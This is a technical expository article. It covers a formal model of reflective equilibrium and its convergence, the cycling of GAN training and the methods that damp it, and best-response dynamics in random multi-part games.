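Beisbart and colleagues work through an example with seven sentences. Sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆ (written ¬s₆). Sentence s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and ¬s₄, so s₁ and s₂ can't both be true. The person starts out accepting s₃ to s₇, and the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Their formulas give these values of Z:

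| Step | Part revised | Theory | Commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theory | s₂, s₃ | s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.9705 |
| 2 | commitments | s₂, s₃ | ¬s₁, s₂, s₃, ¬s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.9867 |
| 3 | theory | s₂ | ¬s₁, s₂, s₃, ¬s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.9908 |
| 4 | commitments | s₂ | ¬s₁, s₂, ¬s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.9918 |

Two more steps change nothing. The person has reversed s₄ and dropped s₃, although neither was in conflict with any other initial commitment.

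The principle s₃ stays in the theory at step 1 but is dropped at step 3. The penalties are squared, so an extra mismatch matters more when there are already several. Leaving s₃ out in step 1 would have lowered the account term by 0.030 and raised systematicity by 0.011. By step 3 the commitments fit the theory perfectly, and dropping s₃ lowers the account term by only 0.007. In step 4, dropping the commitment to s₃ gains 0.0071 in account and loses 0.0061 in faithfulness, so with a slightly higher weight on faithfulness the person would still believe s₃.

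In step 1, the theory consisting of s₁ and s₇ has exactly the same score as the one consisting of s₂ and s₃, so the model picks one at random. This choice determines the person's final values. If the model picks s₁ and s₇, the person ends up with s₁ as the only principle, and accepts s₁, ¬s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ and ¬s₆. The two possible end states contradict each other on four of the seven sentences, and both have a Z of 0.9918, the highest value reachable from this start.

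The formulas also allow rather empty results. Every theory with a single principle has a systematicity of 1, however little it implies. If the person starts with only s₃ and s₇, which have no bearing on each other, the process picks one at random as the theory and drops the other. The person is left with one belief, which is also the theory, and no other state has a higher Z. Such endings are rare in larger simulations, but they count as full equilibria.

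### The pull of the starting point

Faithfulness is included because giving it no weight would be worse. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) note in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* that any single principle, taken together with everything it implies, would then be a best possible state. Z would rank a principle that contradicts all of the person's original views as highly as one that fits them. Those views would still have some influence, because the first theory has to fit C₀.

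Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, give a similar reason for keeping the result tied to the initial commitments. Without that tie, a person could reach equilibrium by choosing any theory and adapting every judgement to it. Some revisions would also change what the theory is about. For example, a theory on which promises have no normative force is hardly a theory of promises.

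The process needs only the shared measure to converge, but it stays near the start only if faithfulness refers to something fixed, here C₀. If faithfulness referred to the person's most recent commitments instead, it would work like a proximal term, penalising each move separately. The process would still stop, because no change to the commitments could go through unless it improved account. But the penalties would no longer build up with distance from the start. In step 4 above, dropping s₃ would lower Z by 0.002 through faithfulness instead of 0.006, since the earlier reversal of s₄ would no longer count. A series of small revisions could then take a person a long way from their original values before the process settled.

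### How often the process finds the best state

A fixed point need not have the highest possible Z, because some improvements, as in Warga's example, require changing both parts at once. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process on the seven-sentence example from 500 random starting points. They found that 95% of the fixed points were global optima, meaning that no state had a higher Z. Of these, 75% were full equilibria, in which the theory also implies all the commitments and nothing else. When they used the paper's four worked examples and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%.

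Those results come from a single small set of arguments. Freivogel and Cacean tested the model more widely, using 200 randomly generated sets of arguments on six to nine sentences, 20 starting points for each, and 36 combinations of weights. They did this for four versions of the model, giving 576,000 set-ups in total. In the original version, 76% of the fixed points were global optima. With penalties that grow in proportion to the mismatch instead of its square, the figure was 73%.

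The other two versions let the person change their attitude to only one sentence per step, which is closer to how people revise their views. Only 33% of fixed points were global optima in the version with squared penalties, and 45% in the version with proportional ones. These shares fell as the number of sentences grew, which is a bad sign for real debates, since they involve far more than nine sentences.

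The weights also make a big difference. In the original version, the share of global optima among fixed points ranged from 31% to 98%, and it tended to be lowest when account had a high weight. This makes some sense, because account is the only measure that depends on both parts. With no weight on account, each part could find its best state independently, and Beisbart and colleagues prove that every fixed point is then a global optimum. A heavy weight on account can prevent either part from changing first. But the share doesn't simply fall as account's weight rises, since they prove the same result for the case where account has all the weight.

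Full equilibria were much rarer than in the original example, making up only 11.5% of global optima with squared penalties and 27.5% with proportional ones. So the guarantee that the process stops is only weak evidence that it stops in the state the method is meant to reach.

### Do different people end up with the same values?

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguish two kinds of convergence. The first is a single person always reaching the same end from a given starting point, and the second is people with different starting points all reaching the same end. They grant the first for the sake of argument and deny the second.

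Freivogel tested both with the original version of the model. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments on seven sentences and gave each two random starting points. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and he excluded the rest, arguing that only the best outcomes can count against the method. From 77% of the remaining starts, the process could reach only one full equilibrium. From the other 23%, it could reach several, depending on how random choices broke ties. So even the kind of convergence that Kelly and McGrath grant often fails.

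In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) the two equilibria were the same. Freivogel considers this respectable for random starting points. But nearly three quarters of these pairs ended up with different values, although both people accepted the same arguments and used the same weights.

Milder forms of agreement did increase. Two sets of commitments are compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7% to 31%. Part of this rise probably has little to do with people moving closer together, because a set that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set, and the process removes such contradictions. Freivogel also measured similarity sentence by sentence, and the average rose from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical. But 17% of the pairs that began compatible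 ended up incompatible, because each person chose a simple theory that conflicted with the other's.

Freivogel then took 30 sets of arguments and ran the process on each from all 2,186 possible non-empty starting points. A median of 870 starting points per set led to a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria reached was only 22. This counts against the charge that the method can justify any set of views. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in at least one of these equilibria and rejected in another.

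He repeated the tests with other weights:

| Weights on account, systematicity, faithfulness | Starts with only one end | Pairs with the same end | Median number of different ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |

The number of end points falls steadily as the weight on systematicity rises. Faithfulness seems to matter less, since raising its weight from 0.10 to 0.25 with systematicity held at 0.20 hardly changes the number. Five combinations of weights are too few to be sure, but the results fit Freivogel's explanation that the demand for simple, wide-ranging theories rules out most candidates. People agree more because they share a preference for such theories, so their agreement is not evidence that the theories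 are right.

The people in these simulations also reason alone. Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter built another model, in which people can see how others have classified the same cases. Groups that communicated more were more likely to converge on the same principle, according to Brun, Betz and Beisbart's (2025) introduction to a collection of papers on reflective equilibrium.

### A coherent result from bad judgements

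Kelly and McGrath conclude that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify the views it produces. A related objection is that the method may simply organise the terrible judgements someone starts with. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave an example from reasoning about chance. Some people believe that a win is due after a run of losses, and they might well accept this as a general principle. Their principle and judgements would then agree, even though both would be wrong.

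The formal model shows how hard it can be to change such a position. If a person's initial commitments consist of one principle and everything it implies, then account, systematicity and faithfulness are all 1, so Z starts at its maximum and nothing will ever change. This is true of both s₁ with its implications and s₂ with its own, although the two positions contradict each other. Z doesn't depend on what the sentences mean, so it can't be used to tell a decent principle from a monstrous one.

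Beisbart and Brun reply that the objection partly rests on too high a standard, since justification doesn't guarantee truth and no method can turn arbitrary input into sensible results. But they accept that a good method should help people find and correct bad judgements, and they argue that reflective equilibrium can do this in its wide form, where the position must also fit background theories. Someone who accepts probability theory has a reason to give up the belief that a win is due. Theories about perception, memory or prejudice can likewise discredit judgements from unreliable sources. If someone can't resolve the conflicts, they never reach equilibrium, and their bad judgements remain unjustified.

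This seems a good answer for people whose background theories are sound. But those theories need justification too, and on Beisbart and Brun's account it also comes from reflective equilibrium. A person whose theories of evidence are as distorted as their moral judgements could bring them all into agreement.

Beisbart and Brun therefore also require some of the final commitments to have credibility of their own. Following Goodman and the philosopher Catherine Elgin, they hold that coherence can strengthen credibility but can't create it. Critics object that starting with a judgement shows only that a person finds it credible. Kelly and McGrath argue that Rawls's filters for considered judgements don't solve this problem. Beisbart and Brun answer that people's sense of what is credible is reasonably reliable, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume something similar.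 They don't settle how much independent credibility an equilibrium needs, and they assume that coherence can raise modest credibility to the level that justification requires.

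## Two parts with opposed aims: the lesson of adversarial training

In the model of reflective equilibrium, every revision improves a score that principles and judgements share. The two parts of a generative adversarial network (GAN) have opposed scores instead. GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, were for several years among the main tools for generating realistic images. Training them often failed, and between 2017 and 2019 researchers worked out much of the reason. Image generation now largely uses other methods, but the explanation also applies to other pairs of parts with opposed aims.

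The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator gives each image a number D, which should be high for the generator's fakes and low for real images. Training adjusts the generator's parameters θ and the discriminator's parameters ψ using one function:

L(θ, ψ) = average of f(D(fake)) + average of f(−D(real))

Here f is an increasing function, usually f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Training adjusts the generator to lower L and the discriminator to raise it. If both networks are flexible enough, the only Nash equilibrium is the one the designer wants, where the generator's images have the same distribution as the real ones and D is 0 for all of them.

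### Why there is no shared measure

The generator's score is −L and the discriminator's is L, so the two cross-derivatives in the test for a strict potential are always equal in size and opposite in sign. They match only if both are zero, which would mean that neither network's state affected how the other should change.

Two parts with opposed scores can still have a potential. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which x minimises x² + y² and y minimises −(x² + y²). One part's gain is the other's loss, but x² − y² is a potential because neither part affects the other's incentive.

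When the parts do interact, even the looser kind of shared measure can be impossible. If L = θψ, the state can go from (1, 1) through (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) back to (1, 1), and the part that moves gains 2 at each step. As in the flipping case, this loop rules out a shared measure.

With a perfect discriminator, ψ would always be a best response to θ, so L would depend only on θ, and the generator would instead be minimising an ordinary function that measures how far its images are from the real ones. In practice the discriminator gets only one or a few updates for each change to the generator.

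Many GANs also use a slightly different score for the generator, which gives it stronger gradients early in training. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the two scores then no longer add up to zero, but the critical points stay the same.

### Descent and rotation

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues look at how each part's gradient responds to changes in every part. They collect these effects in a matrix J, whose entry in row i and column j shows how much a small change in number j alters the gradient of the loss that number i follows. Any such matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

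S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If A is zero everywhere, the parts have a strict potential, and gradient steps descend it. If S is zero everywhere, the system is what the paper calls a Hamiltonian game, after the physics of motion without friction. With infinitely short steps, the combined gradient of such a system never changes length. The state therefore can't approach an equilibrium, where that length would be zero.

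For example, suppose x and y both minimise xy. Each has an effect of +1 on the other's gradient, so J is symmetric. From most starting points, the state moves away from (0, 0) and xy falls without limit. If y minimises −xy instead, x's effect on y's gradient becomes −1, so J is antisymmetric and the state circles (0, 0).

Most systems have both parts. In the flipping case of the earlier two-number example (a = 1, b = −1), S pulls each number towards 0 with strength 2, and A rotates the state with strength 2. Shorter steps stopped the flipping because they let the descent take effect. A pure rotation has no descent, so shortening the steps is not enough.

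The split applies to the matrix at each state but doesn't always carry over to the whole system. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*, note that a game can't in general be written as the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game. According to *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024), the split also depends on the coordinates used to describe the state. That paper gives a decomposition without these problems for games with finitely many choices. In its simulations, which mix a rotating game with a potential game, play stops returning near its starting point as the potential game's share grows.

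### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a GAN to one parameter per part. All the real data sit at the point 0, and all the generator's output sits at the point θ. The discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ, so D(x) = ψx. They call this the Dirac-GAN, because a Dirac distribution puts all its probability on one point. The function L becomes f(θψ) + f(0), and the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. If both parts follow their gradients in infinitely short steps, they move at these rates:

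dθ/dt = −f′(θψ)ψ

dψ/dt = f′(θψ)θ

Near the equilibrium, the matrix of these rates has zeros on its diagonal and −f′(0) and f′(0) off it. Its eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i. They describe a rate of change rather than a whole update, so the state converges if their real parts are negative. Here the real parts are zero, so to a first approximation the state circles the equilibrium at a constant distance.

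That leaves open whether it might creep inwards very slowly. But the rate of change of θ² + ψ² is

2θ × (−f′(θψ)ψ) + 2ψ × f′(θψ)θ = 0

so the distance from the equilibrium never changes, wherever the parts start. With f(t) = t, the state moves round a circle at constant speed. Here is the first half of a lap:

| Point in the lap | θ | ψ | Generator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | Still, because D is flat | Raises its slope, so that the fakes score higher than the real data |
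| One eighth | 0.71 | 0.71 | Moves towards 0 | Still raising its slope |
| One quarter | 0 | 1 | Passes 0 at full speed, because the slope is at its steepest | Still, because fakes and real data coincide |
| Three eighths | −0.71 | 0.71 | Moves away from 0 | Lowers its slope, because the fakes now score lower than the real data |
| One half | −1 | 0 | Still, because D is flat | Slope passes through 0 and becomes negative |

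The second half of the cycle mirrors the first. The generator's output is perfect twice in every cycle, but the discriminator's slope is steepest at those moments, so the output keeps moving. The discriminator flattens its slope only after the output has moved to the other side, and by the time the slope reaches 0, the output is as far away as it was at the start.

The value of L does not reveal this. The product θψ is 0 at the start, when the output is at its worst, and 0 again a quarter of a lap later, when the output is perfect. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about full-sized GANs, whose two losses are a poor guide to image quality.

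### Moving at the same time or in turn

Real training takes steps of some size h. If f(t) = t and both parts move at the same time, each responding to the other's old position, then θ becomes θ − hψ and ψ becomes ψ + hθ, which multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h². Each step follows the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. With h = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 37% per lap and about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

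Shorter steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With h = 0.01, an equivalent run takes 10,000 steps, and the distance still grows by 65%. Shrinking h during training doesn't bring the state back either, since 1 + h² is greater than 1 for every positive h. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin prove that the distance grows for other choices of f too.

If the parts take turns, the discriminator responds to the generator's new position, and ψ becomes ψ + h(θ − hψ). Multiplying out shows that this leaves a slightly different quantity unchanged:

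θ² + ψ² − hθψ

For h below 2, the states with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse, so the system stays on a closed orbit. If h = 0.1 and the system starts at (1, 0), its distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. At h = 2 the ellipse becomes two parallel lines, and the state can move along them arbitrarily far from the equilibrium. Above 2, the distance grows exponentially. Updating the discriminator five times per turn doesn't stop the rotation, and it lowers the limit on h from 2 to about 0.89.

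Taking turns prevents the outward spiral but doesn't make the parts settle. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of all the states visited does approach the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/t after t steps. If the parts move simultaneously, the average diverges too. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) explains that averaging also isn't guaranteed to work in problems without the right convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

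A proximal term, which stopped the long jumps in systems with a shared measure, doesn't help here if each part applies it on its own turn. If θ minimises θψ plus its squared move divided by 2h, its new value is θ − hψ, which is the ordinary gradient step. The update for ψ also reduces to its gradient step, so the system follows the same ellipse as before.

### What damps the rotation

With f(t) = t and infinitely short steps, θ moves exactly like a weight on a frictionless spring. The discriminator's slope corresponds to the weight's velocity with the sign reversed, so the generator overshoots. The remedies add something like friction.

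One way is to charge the discriminator for having a slope. A zero-centred gradient penalty subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from its score, and this adds −γψ to the rate at which ψ changes. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for any positive γ, so the state converges if it starts near enough to the equilibrium and the steps are short enough. With f(t) = t, the rotation disappears at γ = 2. Raising γ further slows convergence, because the discriminator reacts too weakly to correct the generator. At γ = 4, the eigenvalue closer to zero is about −0.27, compared with −1 at γ = 2. The penalty does not move the equilibrium, because ψ is already 0 there.

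In larger networks the penalty applies to the slope of D with respect to the image. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin propose two versions. R₁ averages the squared slope over real images, and R₂ averages it over fakes.

Adding random noise to both real and fake data has a similar effect. Without noise, all the data is at 0 when θ = 0, so the discriminator's slope doesn't affect its loss. With noise, the real and fake points are spread over the same region, so any slope gives confident scores that are often wrong. The usual f penalizes confident errors more than it rewards confident successes, so the discriminator flattens. With f(t) = t, the penalty and reward are equal, and noise doesn't damp the rotation.

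Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, had earlier proposed consensus optimisation, which penalises both parts for the length of their combined gradient. This pulls the state towards points where both parts stop moving, and it makes the Dirac-GAN converge. But Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues show that if two parts share a loss with a sharp peak at (0, 0), a strong enough consensus term draws them to the peak, the worst state available. Their own method, symplectic gradient adjustment, uses only A in its correction, so it leaves systems with a strict potential unchanged.

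Other methods keep the scores as they are and change the step. In the extragradient method, both parts take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply them from the original position. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the trial step leads to (1, 0.1). There the discriminator has a slope, so the generator's gradient is no longer zero, and the actual step goes to (0.99, 0.1). The squared distance falls from 1 to 0.9901, while the plain simultaneous step would have raised it to 1.01.

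The optimistic method avoids the trial step. It doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, which assumes that the gradient will keep changing as it just has. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain that both methods work because they approximate a joint proximal step, in which each part responds to the position the other will have after the step. On L = θψ, a proximal step divides the squared distance by 1 + h², the same factor by which simultaneous steps multiply it.

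The methods differ greatly in speed. This table gives the distance from the equilibrium for f(t) = t and h = 0.1, starting from (1, 0):

| Method | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating steps | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Simultaneous, zero-centred penalty, γ = 1 | 0.008 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
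| Simultaneous, consensus optimisation, γ = 1 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The penalties act faster because their damping is proportional to h, while the damping from looking ahead is proportional to h². With short steps the difference is large. But looking ahead doesn't require adding a term to either part's score or choosing γ.

### Two remedies that fail on this example

The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, uses f(t) = t and limits how steep D can be. It was designed so that, with a perfect discriminator, the generator would minimise a smoothly varying distance to the real data. But near the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, D's slope is well below the limit, so the limit has no effect and the two parts circle the equilibrium as before.

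A popular variant, WGAN-GP, replaces the limit with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1. On the Dirac-GAN, this penalty pushes ψ away from its equilibrium value, 0. Near the equilibrium, it moves ψ by about γh at every step, so the moves can't shrink to zero. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin prove that neither method converges with a fixed step length and a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. They note that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal might change this.

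Unequal learning rates don't stop the cycling either. If θ moves at rate p and ψ at rate q, the conserved quantity is qθ² + pψ², so the circle becomes an ellipse. Making one part learn much faster does help in some systems, including certain pairs of policy and critic, but the proof that it helps in GANs assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously with the generator. That assumption fails in the Dirac-GAN, which has no best discriminator unless θ is 0, because a steeper slope always separates the two points better.

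### From one parameter to whole networks

The problem in the two-parameter Dirac-GAN can also arise in networks with millions of parameters. Earlier work had proved that ordinary GAN training converges near the equilibrium if the data spread over the whole space of possible images, but natural images probably don't. Almost every random grid of pixels looks like static, and the realistic ones lie on a much thinner set. Even when the generator is perfect, the discriminator can then have a slope pointing off that set without doing any worse at its task, and this slope pushes the generator away just as ψ does in the Dirac-GAN.

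Data that nearly lie on a thin set cause trouble too. If the eigenvalues are −a ± bi, simultaneous steps converge only if

h < 2a/(a² + b²)

The limit is 1 when a = b = 1, but only about 0.02 when a = 0.01 and b = 1. *The Numerics of GANs* tests this on eight tight clusters of points arranged in a circle. With ordinary training, the generator was still jumping among the clusters after 20,000 steps, and most of the measured eigenvalues near the equilibrium had real parts close to zero. Consensus optimisation made the real parts more negative, and training converged smoothly.

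Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin prove that R₁ or R₂ alone makes training converge for general networks if the generator can match the data exactly and training starts close enough to the equilibrium. In their experiments, R₁ was enough to train a generator on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, while training without a penalty failed quickly.

The requirement to start close matters in practice. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained a small GAN with R₁ alone, and it diverged early. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 didn't help. Each time, the discriminator's slope exploded on the fakes, where R₁ doesn't apply. Early in training, fakes and real images are far apart, so a powerful discriminator can be flat on the real images and very steep on the fakes. Training became stable when they used R₁ and R₂ together.

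The toy model also fails to predict some successes. WGAN-GP has worked well in many applications despite failing on the Dirac-GAN, and Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin do not explain why. A result about behaviour near an exact equilibrium may matter less for networks that never reach one, and people usually stop training once the images look good.

### Oscillation is different from mode collapse

GANs can also fail by producing too little variety. For example, a generator trained on handwritten digits may make convincing pictures of only some of them. This failure is called mode dropping when the generator leaves out some kinds of image, and mode collapse when it produces only a few kinds or just one. Either can persist after the system has settled.

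Huang and colleagues separated this failure from instability using images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common kinds. They varied both the penalty and the loss:

| Loss | R₁ only | R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | diverged | stable, 693 of 1,000 kinds |
| Relativistic | diverged | stable, all 1,000 kinds |

With the classic loss, the discriminator only has to separate fakes from real images. If a single boundary can separate them, the generator can satisfy the loss by moving all its images just past that boundary, regardless of which kinds of image they are. The relativistic loss averages f(D(fake) − D(real)) over pairs, so it compares each fake with a real image. Earlier work had proved that this removes the local minima in which the generator leaves out some kinds of image.

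The relativistic loss doesn't remove the rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, D(fake) − D(real) is ψθ − 0, so the relativistic loss is f(θψ) and the parts circle exactly as before. The penalties stabilised the classic GAN, but it still failed to produce 307 kinds of image. In this experiment, each repair fixed only one of the two failures.

A single batch of images may not show whether a GAN is cycling or has collapsed. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* notes that overshooting can make a GAN cycle between different kinds of image. Its generator may then show little variety at any one moment but a lot over time, so comparing batches from different points in training would help to tell the two failures apart.

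### What recent GANs use

Huang and colleagues built their combination of the relativistic loss, R₁ and R₂ into a GAN called R3GAN. They started from a stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020. They measured quality on face photographs by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The new loss improved FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, but it made training stable enough to modernise the networks. That lowered FID to 7.05, compared with 7.52 for the full StyleGAN2. After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached 2.75. They did not test it on large text-to-image tasks.

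Others have since adopted the recipe. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate embryo images. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) trains a baseline GAN with the same loss and penalties, reducing the penalty strength from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, names noise and zero-centred penalties as the two ways to make training locally convergent.

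WGAN-GP is also still in use. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) applies its one-centred penalty at every discriminator update, and *CANMentor* (2026) uses WGAN-GP in a system that detects intrusions into vehicle networks. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which generates pictures of bacterial colonies from DNA sequences, uses it partly because its gradients stay informative early in training, when fake and real images hardly overlap. That is a fair reason, but it concerns the start of training, and the Dirac-GAN shows what can go wrong at the end.

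The relativistic loss depends only on differences between the discriminator's scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change it. Their overall level can therefore drift, just as the state could drift along the line of fixed points when ab was 1. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), which also uses R₁ and R₂, adds a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, that keeps the scores centred and stops them from drifting without bound.

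## Three or more parts, and the order in which they move

As Bolte and Pauwels's example showed, choosing the next part at random doesn't change the path when only two parts take turns making best responses. With three parts, two may be able to improve at the same time, and whichever moves first can change or remove the other's improvement. The order of turns can then determine whether the system ever settles.

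### Best responses as arrows

Suppose each part has a finite number of options and always has exactly one best response to what the others are doing. We can then draw each state of the system as a dot, with an arrow from one state to another if a single part would make that change by switching to its best response. Game theorists call this the best-response graph. In a state with no arrows leading out, every part is already at its best response, so the state is a Nash equilibrium and the system stays there once it arrives.

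If the parts share a measure, the graph has no loops, and any order in which every part keeps getting a turn leads to a dead end. Without a shared measure, a single graph can contain both loops and dead ends.

Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, give an example with three parts that have two options each. The state (2, 1, 1) means that part 1 uses option 2 and the others use option 1. The only stable state is (1, 2, 1). Here is what happens from (1, 1, 1) if the parts move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3:

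| Turn | Part that moves | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | (2, 2, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | (2, 2, 2), no change |
| 5 | 2 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 6 | 3 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 7 | 1 | (2, 1, 1), no change |

From here the system repeats turns 2 to 7 forever. Once per cycle it reaches (2, 2, 1), where part 1's best response would lead straight to the stable state. But part 2 has just moved, so part 3 goes next and takes the system to (2, 2, 2), where part 1 would gain nothing by moving. Powell's three-variable loop depended on the same kind of timing.

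Other orders lead to the stable state. In the order 1, 3, 2, part 1 moves the system to (2, 1, 1), part 3 stays put, part 2 moves the system to (2, 2, 1), and part 1 then moves it to the stable state. If part 2 goes first, the system reaches the stable state in one turn. If each turn goes to a part drawn at random, part 1 has an even chance of moving before part 3 whenever the state is (2, 2, 1). Heinrich and colleagues point out that the system must then eventually settle.

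### How often two parts settle

Heinrich and colleagues study random games to find out how typical this example is. They draw every part's score in every state independently from a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each of a part's options is then equally likely to be its best response, whatever the other parts are doing, so every possible best-response graph is equally likely.

Some of these systems have no stable state. In a random system with three parts and ten options each, a given state is stable with probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10. There are 1,000 states, so the average number of stable states is exactly 1. In large random systems, the number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a 37% chance that there are none. So no order of turns can make more than about 63% of these large systems settle.

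With two parts and m options each, the chance of settling is about √(π/m) when m is large, which is 18% for 100 options and 1.8% for 10,000. A part always responds in the same way to a given option of the other part, so the path starts to repeat as soon as the moving part picks an option it has used before. If that is its current option, the system is at a stable state, and if it is an older one, the system is in a loop. The path lasts about √(πm) turns on average before it repeats, and on each turn the chance that the best response is the current option is 1/m. Multiplying the two gives √(π/m). With 100 options, there are about 18 turns with a 1% chance each, which gives the 18%.

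About 63% of these systems have a stable state, but two parts with 100 options each fail to reach it in roughly seven out of ten of those. Moving in a random order doesn't help. The parts follow the same path but take about twice as long.

*When "Better" is better than "Best"* (2020) shows that two parts very probably reach a stable state, if there is one, when the moving part picks any option better than its current one, not necessarily the best. Always picking the best option leaves only one path out of each state, which can keep the parts in a loop. Accepting any improvement allows several paths, some of which lead out of the loop. In the earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, accepting any improvement had the opposite effect, so neither rule is safer in general.

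### Fixed and random orders with more parts

With three or more parts, the chance of settling under a fixed order goes to zero as the number of parts grows, or as at least two parts get more and more options. Let n be the number of parts, and let q be the product of their numbers of options, leaving out the part that has the most. Heinrich and colleagues prove that the chance lies between

1/(4√n √q) and 6n√(log q)/√q

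For ten parts with ten options each, q is a billion and the upper limit is about 0.9%. The reasoning is similar to the two-part case. The path typically starts to repeat after on the order of √q turns, ignoring slower-growing factors, and each turn has at most about a 1/q chance of reaching a stable state.

When the parts move in a random order, the system nearly always settles if it has a stable state. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) proved this for many parts with two options each. Heinrich and colleagues found the same in simulations with more options, even for fairly small systems, and conjectured that it holds generally for three or more parts.

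Later proofs mostly confirm the conjecture. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), Johnston, Savery and colleagues call a game connected if it has a stable state and the arrows lead from every unstable state to every stable one. If the parts of a connected game move in random order, it is certain to settle eventually. They prove that when there are many parts relative to the number of options, the share of unconnected games among those with a stable state shrinks exponentially with the number of parts.

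If the number of parts stays fixed while the number of options grows, a few games still aren't connected. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at about 1.3% for three parts and 0.002% for four. Some of these games have another stable state that every unstable state can reach. For three parts, the paper's formulas imply that a random order fails to settle in only about 0.5% of games with a stable state.

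| Number of parts | Fixed order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with m options each | settles with probability about √(π/m) | the same |
| Three or more | probability goes to 0 as the game grows | nearly always settles if a stable state exists |

The guarantee of eventually reaching a stable state may be of little practical use in a large system, however, because Johnston and colleagues expect a similar random procedure to take exponential time. Heinrich and colleagues also tried in-between orders, in which three parts repeat a randomly drawn list of turns. Longer lists led to a stable state more often, but the runs that reached one took more turns on average.

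Johnston and colleagues note that in a connected game with several stable states, whoever sets the order of turns could steer the parts from any unstable state to any stable state, even though every part makes only best responses. If the stable states correspond to different goals, the order of turns can determine which goal the system ends up with.

### Why a designed system may differ

A random game is a useful baseline, but its parts' scores are unrelated, whereas designers usually want the parts to work together. Johnston and colleagues prove that potential games make up a vanishing share of all games with many parts. We can infer little from this rarity about a system whose designer gave every part the same score.

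Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, show how much the relation between scores matters for two parts. Their formulas give these results:

| Relation between the two scores | Average number of stable states with 10 options each | Loops in large games |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5.3 | none |
| Independent | 1 | longest has a length of order √m |
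| Exactly opposed | 0.0001 | longest has a length of order √m |

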